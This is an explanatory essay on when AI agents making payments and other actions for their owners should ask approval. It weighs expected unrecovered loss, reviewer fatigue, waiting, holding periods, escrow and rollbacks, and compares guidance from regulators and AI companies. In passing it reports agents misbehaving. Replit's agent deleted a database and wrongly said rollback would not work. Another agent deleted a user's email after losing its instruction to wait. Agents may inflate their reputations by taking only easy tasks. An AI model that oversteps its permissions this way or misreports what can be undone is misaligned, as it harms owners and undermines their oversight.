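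Rules can change faster than anyone updates an agent. Brazil's 9.3% recovery rate predates a major change to its return mechanism. The new version became compulsory for banks in February 2026, according to a timetable from Banco Central do Brasil (2026). It began tracing money through more accounts on 11 May, as the central bank confirmed in Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026). The old rate may therefore be too low. In September the time for contesting a suspicious return rose from 30 to 80 days, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Banco Central amplia prazo para contestar devolução fraudulenta no Pix* (2026). An agent still using January's rules would have been wrong about both the tracing and the deadline. Every rule an agent stores should have a date and a link to an official page where the agent can check it again.

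Sometimes the law is unsettled. American lawyers disagree about whether an agent's overspending counts as an unauthorised payment, and no court has decided the question. An agent can then use a range of probabilities. For the $1,000 card purchase, as the chance of qualifying rises from 0.1 to 0.8, *U* falls from $939 to $372. If the owner would want the agent to ask at both ends of the range, or at neither, the agent doesn't need to settle the legal question.

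### Should an agent treat the unknown as irreversible?

The simplest policy is to assume that none of the loss can be recovered unless the agent has good evidence otherwise. *U* then equals *L*, because nobody would pay to attempt a hopeless recovery. Waghmare and Sufi follow this policy by classifying every tool their system doesn't recognise as irreversible. This caution is appropriate because an agent that can't find the relevant rule has probably also missed its exceptions.

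The policy's cost depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its card purchases, interrupting the owner costs $5 of her time, and she catches every mistake she is asked about. Asking is worthwhile if 1% of *U* is more than $5, which means *U* is more than $500. If the agent assumes that every purchase is irreversible, it will ask about anything over $500. If it uses the earlier estimate for card purchases, *U* = 0.352*L* + $20, it will ask only about purchases over about $1,364. The assumption therefore causes needless interruptions only for purchases between $500 and about $1,364.

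If the agent makes many purchases in that middle range, legal research could be worth the expense. On the *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon took 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max took five minutes, cost 59 cents and scored almost as well. An $8.74 answer isn't worth buying to avoid one $5 interruption, but it might apply to the next thousand purchases from similar sellers. The research should therefore be done once for each type of action, preferably with a lawyer checking the result, and repeated when the rule changes.

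Assuming that an action can't be reversed is also dangerous if the agent treats doing nothing as safe, because the deadline for a tax election can pass while the agent waits for approval.

After a mistake, the agent should assume the opposite, that the action can be reversed. If $1,000 has gone to the wrong account and trying to recover it costs $20, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 2%. Jason Lemkin recovered his database because he tried the rollback that Replit's agent had told him wouldn't work. An agent that doesn't know whether a payment can be returned should therefore tell its owner at once and help her ask the bank, since the deadline for recovering the money may pass while the agent looks for the rule.

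## How should reversibility change what an agent is permitted to do?

An owner who can estimate the expected unrecovered loss, *U*, can use it to decide when her agent should stop and ask. Every question costs her some time, while a mistake costs her money only if the agent makes one. If *e* is the chance that an action is a mistake and *k* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when:

*e* × *U* > *k*

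*U* came to $372 for a mistaken $1,000 card purchase and $831 for a mistaken $1,000 instant payment to a stranger. Suppose 2% of the agent's payments are mistakes and an interruption costs the owner $10. The card purchase has an expected loss of $7.44, so the agent should go ahead. The instant payment has an expected loss of $16.62, so the agent should ask first. The two payments differ only in the chance of getting the money back.

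Rearranging the rule shows that an agent needs a confidence of at least 1 − *k*/*U* to act alone. This threshold is 97.3% for the card purchase and 98.8% for the instant payment, so an agent that is 98% sure may make the card purchase alone but not the instant payment.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a more general version. An agent may act alone if the probability that action *a* fits its instructions, evidence and rules is at least α(R(*a*)), where R(*a*) scores how severe or important the action is and the threshold α never falls as that score rises. A score based only on the amount at stake would treat the two $1,000 payments alike, while using *U* would distinguish them.

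### What the simple rule assumes

The rule needs a believable value for *e*. The agent's own confidence is a poor source. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), points out that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The agent's past error rate on the same kind of task is a better source. An agent that errs in 2% of all payments might err in 10% of payments to new suppliers, and at 10% it should ask about the card purchase too.

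The rule also has to count harm that happens before anyone reverses the action. Suppose Pellow's agent takes the online shop down by mistake on a Friday evening in December. One click restores it exactly, but by Monday the company has lost £1,000 of profit. At a 2% chance of error, the expected harm is £20, well above the cost of asking. The rule therefore answers the objection that reversible actions can be severe, but only if the owner includes this harm in *U*.

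Another objection is that many small losses add up. Suppose an agent makes 100 instant payments of $400 each. For each payment, *U* is about $344 and the expected loss is $6.89, so the agent never asks. If the mistakes are independent, the agent is right not to ask, because asking about all 100 payments would cost $1,000 and avoid about $689 of expected loss.

But an agent's mistakes are often not independent. fintechpov argues that one wrong address can spread to every later payout, and so doubts that a company can budget for agents' errors as it budgets for fraud. If all 100 payments rely on the same list of addresses, and there is a 2% chance that the list is wrong, the expected loss is still $689, but one question about the list, which costs $10, could avoid it. The agent should therefore apply the rule both to each payment and to anything where one error could affect everything after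 it, such as a supplier's bank details or a currency setting.

### When the person who is asked misses the mistake

So far the owner has caught every mistake. If she catches only a share *d*, the agent should ask when:

*e* × *d* × *U* > *k*

For the instant payment, asking her is worthwhile only if she catches at least 60% of mistakes. If she catches half, each question saves an average of $8.31 and costs $10, so the agent should make the payment without asking.

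The rule gives an agent more freedom when its owner is careless, which seems perverse. This happens because the rule compares only letting the agent act alone with having it ask first. The owner could also forbid the action and do it herself. For a $100,000 instant payment, *U* is about $81,000. The table is calculated for an owner who catches half the agent's mistakes, spends $100 worth of time making the payment herself, and gets it wrong once in 500 times.

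| Permission | Owner's time | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | $0 | $1,622 | $1,622 |
| Agent asks first | $10 | $811 | $821 |
| Owner makes the payment | $100 | $162 | $262 |

A weak reviewer is a reason to forbid the agent from making a payment this large, but also a reason to let it make the $1,000 payment without asking her, since handling that payment herself would cost more than it saved.

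### Does asking more often make people worse at checking?

How many mistakes a reviewer catches probably depends on how many requests she gets. The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received while seeing the same patient.

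Evidence on AI agents is more limited. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a fifth of practitioners said they approve by default. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users approve without checking, because if only 2% of an agent's requests are mistakes, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them.

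The same problem affects a measure in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping them. A low rate could also mean the agent rarely makes mistakes. IMDA's other indicator, how quickly people respond, is a little better, because nobody can check a £4,800 invoice in two seconds. The most direct test would be to add a few wrong requests to the queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many the owner refuses.

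Experienced users may also be changing how they supervise, not just getting tired. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and interrupting when needed. That is sensible for edits to files with a saved history, because the owner can undo them, but not for instant payments, because the money is gone by the time the owner interrupts.

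If requests do tire reviewers, a trivial one costs more than the time it takes. Suppose an owner reviews 20 of those $1,000 instant payments a day and catches 90% of the mistakes, but adding 100 trivial requests lowers that to 60%. She would lose about another $100 a day on the payments, or $1 for each trivial request. If the payments were $10,000 each, every trivial request would add nearly $10 in losses, doubling the cost of asking.

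Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to handle unimportant or fairly certain tasks smoothly and to require more of the reviewer, such as a written justification, when something is uncertain or unexpected. Better approval requests would also help. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and describes how Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. A payment request should also show how the money could be recovered. "Pay £4,800 to a new account; after this, only the recipient can return it" gives Pellow's owner more to consider than "Approve payment?"

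### Keeping a choice open

The rule treats each decision as if the owner had to make it now, but sometimes she will know more on Friday. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of waiting to learn more before starting a project that nobody could undo, such as developing a natural area. If a planner will learn more later, comparing only the average benefits and costs today leads to too much development, because it ignores the chance to use the new information. Sunstein lists the value of that chance, called option value, among people's reasons for worrying about irreversible harm.

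For example, a hotel will decide on Friday whether to order plates from Pellow in a special colour, and there is a 50% chance that it will. The glaze costs £1,000 and is useless for anything else. If the hotel orders, the plates will bring in £2,600 before the cost of the glaze.

| Choice | Hotel orders | Hotel doesn't order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy today, no returns | £1,600 gain | £1,000 loss | £300 gain |
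| Buy today, return for £100 | £1,600 gain | £100 loss | £750 gain |
| Wait until Friday | £1,600 gain | £0 | £800 gain |

An agent that only compared buying with not buying would calculate an average gain of £300 and buy the glaze, even though waiting is worth £500 more. The purchase wouldn't count as a mistake under the permission rule, because the agent would have read everything correctly and followed its instructions, so a low error rate wouldn't protect Pellow.

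Waiting can itself be irreversible. If the supplier sells out on Thursday, waiting is worth nothing, and even buying the glaze without a right of return is better. Pellow should then be willing to pay up to £450 extra for the right to return it. Waiting also gains nothing if no information is coming, so an agent that holds an order overnight just loses a day if neither the hotel nor anyone else will answer before morning.

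A request for approval works the same way, with the owner's answer as the information. If the answer might come too late, the expected loss from the delay goes on the same side of the rule as *k*. The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. IMDA recommends denying the action if supervisors are unreachable. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

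Declining to act is sometimes harder to reverse than acting, so it isn't always the safe default. Suppose the engineer with the $100,000 of shares has told her agent to make the tax election, and it asks her to confirm the share price. By the twentieth day she hasn't replied. If the agent files that day, she has ten days in which the IRS will generally let her revoke the election. If it keeps waiting and she hasn't replied by the end of the thirtieth day, she can never make the election. Filing is therefore more reversible, but the agent should do it only because she had already asked for the election.

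### Making actions easier to undo

Designers can also change the action so that a mistake costs less. The available measures work on different parts of the calculation.

| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that a person releases | Nothing takes effect before release | Preparing the draft can itself have an outside effect, as the OBR's upload did |
| Holding period | The owner has time to notice and cancel | Nobody may look before it ends |
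| Escrow | The money stays available to return | The two sides may disagree about releasing it |
| Reversible payment rail | A rule entitles the payer to the money | Many of an agent's mistakes don't qualify |
| Small test payment | The agent learns whether the details are right | The recipient has to confirm receipt |
| Limit on total exposure | The largest possible loss is smaller | Wrong payments below the limit still go through |

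A holding period delays an action for a fixed time during which the owner can cancel it. Gmail, for example, can hold a sent email for up to 30 seconds. Suppose a bank holds the $1,000 instant payment for an hour, notifies the owner and lets her cancel for free. If she spots half of all mistakes in that hour, *U* falls from $831 to about $426. At a 2% chance of error the expected loss is $8.52, so the agent no longer needs to ask. This arrangement corresponds to "notify", the middle of AWS's three tiers, in which the agent goes ahead but an operator knows about it.

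This saving could easily disappear, though. If the owner would have caught every mistake when asked, notifying her instead is better only if reading the notification takes less than $1.48 worth of her attention. Having an hour to respond also doesn't help her if she is asleep.

In escrow, a third party holds the money until the buyer is satisfied or a deadline passes. This avoids the two main obstacles to recovering an instant payment, which are that the recipient may refuse to return the money or be unable to. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version for agents that hire other agents. The agent doing the work deposits a bond beforehand. The work counts as good unless the customer objects within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money.

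The matching bond should discourage frivolous complaints, but it may also discourage a small company with a good claim and little cash. As with any recovery window, someone has to notice the fault before the window closes. A customer who finds it after that can only damage the other agent's reputation.

fintechpov recommends a small test payment first, with the agent sending the rest only after the recipient confirms receipt through some other trusted channel. This would have caught the USDC payment on the wrong blockchain. It wouldn't catch a duplicate invoice, because the supplier would happily confirm that the account was its own. fintechpov itself warns that a test which passes when the real payment would fail is worse than no test, since it creates false confidence.

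Exposure limits need no cooperation from anyone else. Lobstar Wilde's intended gift was $300 of tokens, so a $1,000 limit on each gift would have prevented nearly all of its loss. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the data company Terminal 3 lets an agent run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any transfer that exceeds it. This keeps the agent from emptying the account, though it could still pay the wrong people within the ceiling.

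A limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making many small ones. fintechpov describes an agent that keeps buying price data through a payment system designed for tiny sums. Each answer looks plausible, so the agent can't tell that the data is out of date, and no payment is large enough to trigger a check. A limit on total spending with one seller would eventually stop the purchases, but checking some of the results before paying again would stop them sooner.

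Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents with good reputations fewer restrictions, but they also note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Even if an agent doesn't choose its tasks this way, a year of correctly edited product listings is weak evidence of how well it would handle a divorce filing.

### Rollbacks that several institutions share

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems outside the agent that shape how it deals with people and institutions. One proposal is rollbacks, tools that void or undo an agent's actions.

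Bithumb could reverse most of its mistake alone, but Citibank needed the lenders to return its money. To reverse a payment like Citibank's, the banks on both sides would need to share a rollback system. A tool adopted only by Citibank would just have sent the lenders another request to return the money. If the lenders' banks had agreed beforehand to hold and return a mistaken payment reported within a day, Citibank's notices might have recovered the money that week.

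Such an agreement could cover less than a whole payment rail. Pellow and its glaze supplier could agree that either may cancel an agent's order within 24 hours, and that the supplier won't start work until that period ends. The supplier would then have to cancel on request, instead of being free to refuse. The agreement has to be part of the contract. Quoine was held in breach for cancelling trades because the document it relied on wasn't part of its contract.

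Even under a shared system, a bank could automatically return a payment after the supplier had shipped the glaze, leaving the supplier without the money or the glaze. Rollbacks therefore work best with a delay, so that nobody relies on the action while someone can still cancel it.

### Who pays when reversal is easy?

Easy reversal can shift a loss onto someone else. If the customer in Ohio returns the $640 dinner set her agent bought by mistake and gets a full refund, her *U* is close to zero and her agent has little reason to ask before the next purchase. But Pellow has paid to ship the plates and must inspect and repack them. If this costs Pellow $60 per return and the agent makes such mistakes in 2% of orders, Pellow loses an average of $1.20 on each order the agent places.

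If agents place a large share of orders, sellers will respond to the cost of returns. They could raise prices for everyone, refuse orders from agents, or sell more goods as final sale, which would make purchases harder to reverse. Similarly, if payments stay revocable for a week, suppliers could wait a week before shipping.

Easy reversal also invites abuse. A customer who regrets a purchase can blame her agent, just as some cardholders already report their own purchases as fraud. Purchase protection such as American Express's has the same weakness, although the card company covers the loss.

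One remedy is to count everybody's losses in *U*, including the seller's. With *U* at $60 plus her own trouble, the Ohio customer's agent still wouldn't need to ask about a dinner set, since 2% of $60 is far less than an interruption costs. But it would need to ask about a 400-piece wedding order, which a calculation based on her refund alone wouldn't show.

Without a cancellation fee, an agent's owner has little reason to consider the losses its mistakes cause other people. If taking back a mistaken order costs Pellow $60 and it charges the customer that amount, Pellow loses nothing and the customer has a reason to consider the $60 when deciding what the agent may do. The fee should be no more than the real cost, or sellers would profit from agents' mistakes and have a reason to design confusing checkouts. Consumer law would also have to allow the fee, and the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal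 limits what a seller can charge.

### What official and company guidance recommends

Several organisations now use reversibility in their guidance for agents, though they don't mean the same thing by it.

IMDA comes closest to including legal reversibility. It lists how easily an agent's changes can be reversed as a risk factor, and says reversal may be difficult if the changes "trigger downstream obligations", such as a contract or sale. But a few pages later, it gives making payments and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions that could require approval. On that reading, a thank-you email or a scheduled payment that can still be cancelled would need the same approval as an instant payment.

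IMDA's framework also shows how hard it is to sort actions by reversibility. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored its IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%. The first group, described as fully reversible, includes requests for access. Dayos can withdraw access, but it can't undo the disclosure if an employee has already read a salary list. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access as hard to recover from, and Dayos itself puts "permission modifications" in the group its agent may not handle. A periodic audit of the first group would find the error, but too late to prevent the disclosure.

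Tomašev and colleagues define reversibility as the degree to which a task's effects can be undone. They would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are unimportant and highly reversible, and require explicit confirmation before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. Their examples of irreversible tasks are executing a trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider. These examples sort actions by type, even though the definition allows for degrees. Sorting by type is a reasonable starting assumption, but exchanges have cancelled trades, and Railway restored PocketOS's deleted database.

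AWS lets agents act alone if an action is low-risk *and* reversible, and requires approval if it is high-risk *or* irreversible. Requiring approval in either case is a good answer to the objection that reversible actions can be severe, since an agent would need approval to switch off a hospital's pagers. But trivial actions that nobody can undo also need approval. A harmless email would need it just as the $100,000 payment does, although the permission rule would let the email go out without approval because *U* is tiny.

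OpenAI and Anthropic also give guidance to the models themselves. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the update moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they explicitly can. He regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

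An action's main effect can be irreversible, not only its side effects. Pellow's announcement did its damage through its main effect, telling customers that the range was ending. Mowshowitz similarly asks why the rule on treating effects as real mentions only side effects. The updated Spec does use a sent email as an example of a choice people regret. The model may help the user reflect before sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that she will regret sending it as her decision.

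The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is closer to the permission rule, because it takes the drawbacks of stopping into account. Under it, Claude should consider how severe and reversible a harm would be. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person, such as by making its choices clear and reversible while it keeps working. It should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The word "destructive" has the same weakness here as in MCP's hints, because a duplicate payment or an unwanted tax election can do harm without deleting anything.

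A model may also fail to follow its guidance. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. If Summer Yue's email program had required a confirmation from her phone before deleting anything, her agent could not have deleted her email without her approval, even if it had lost the instruction to wait.
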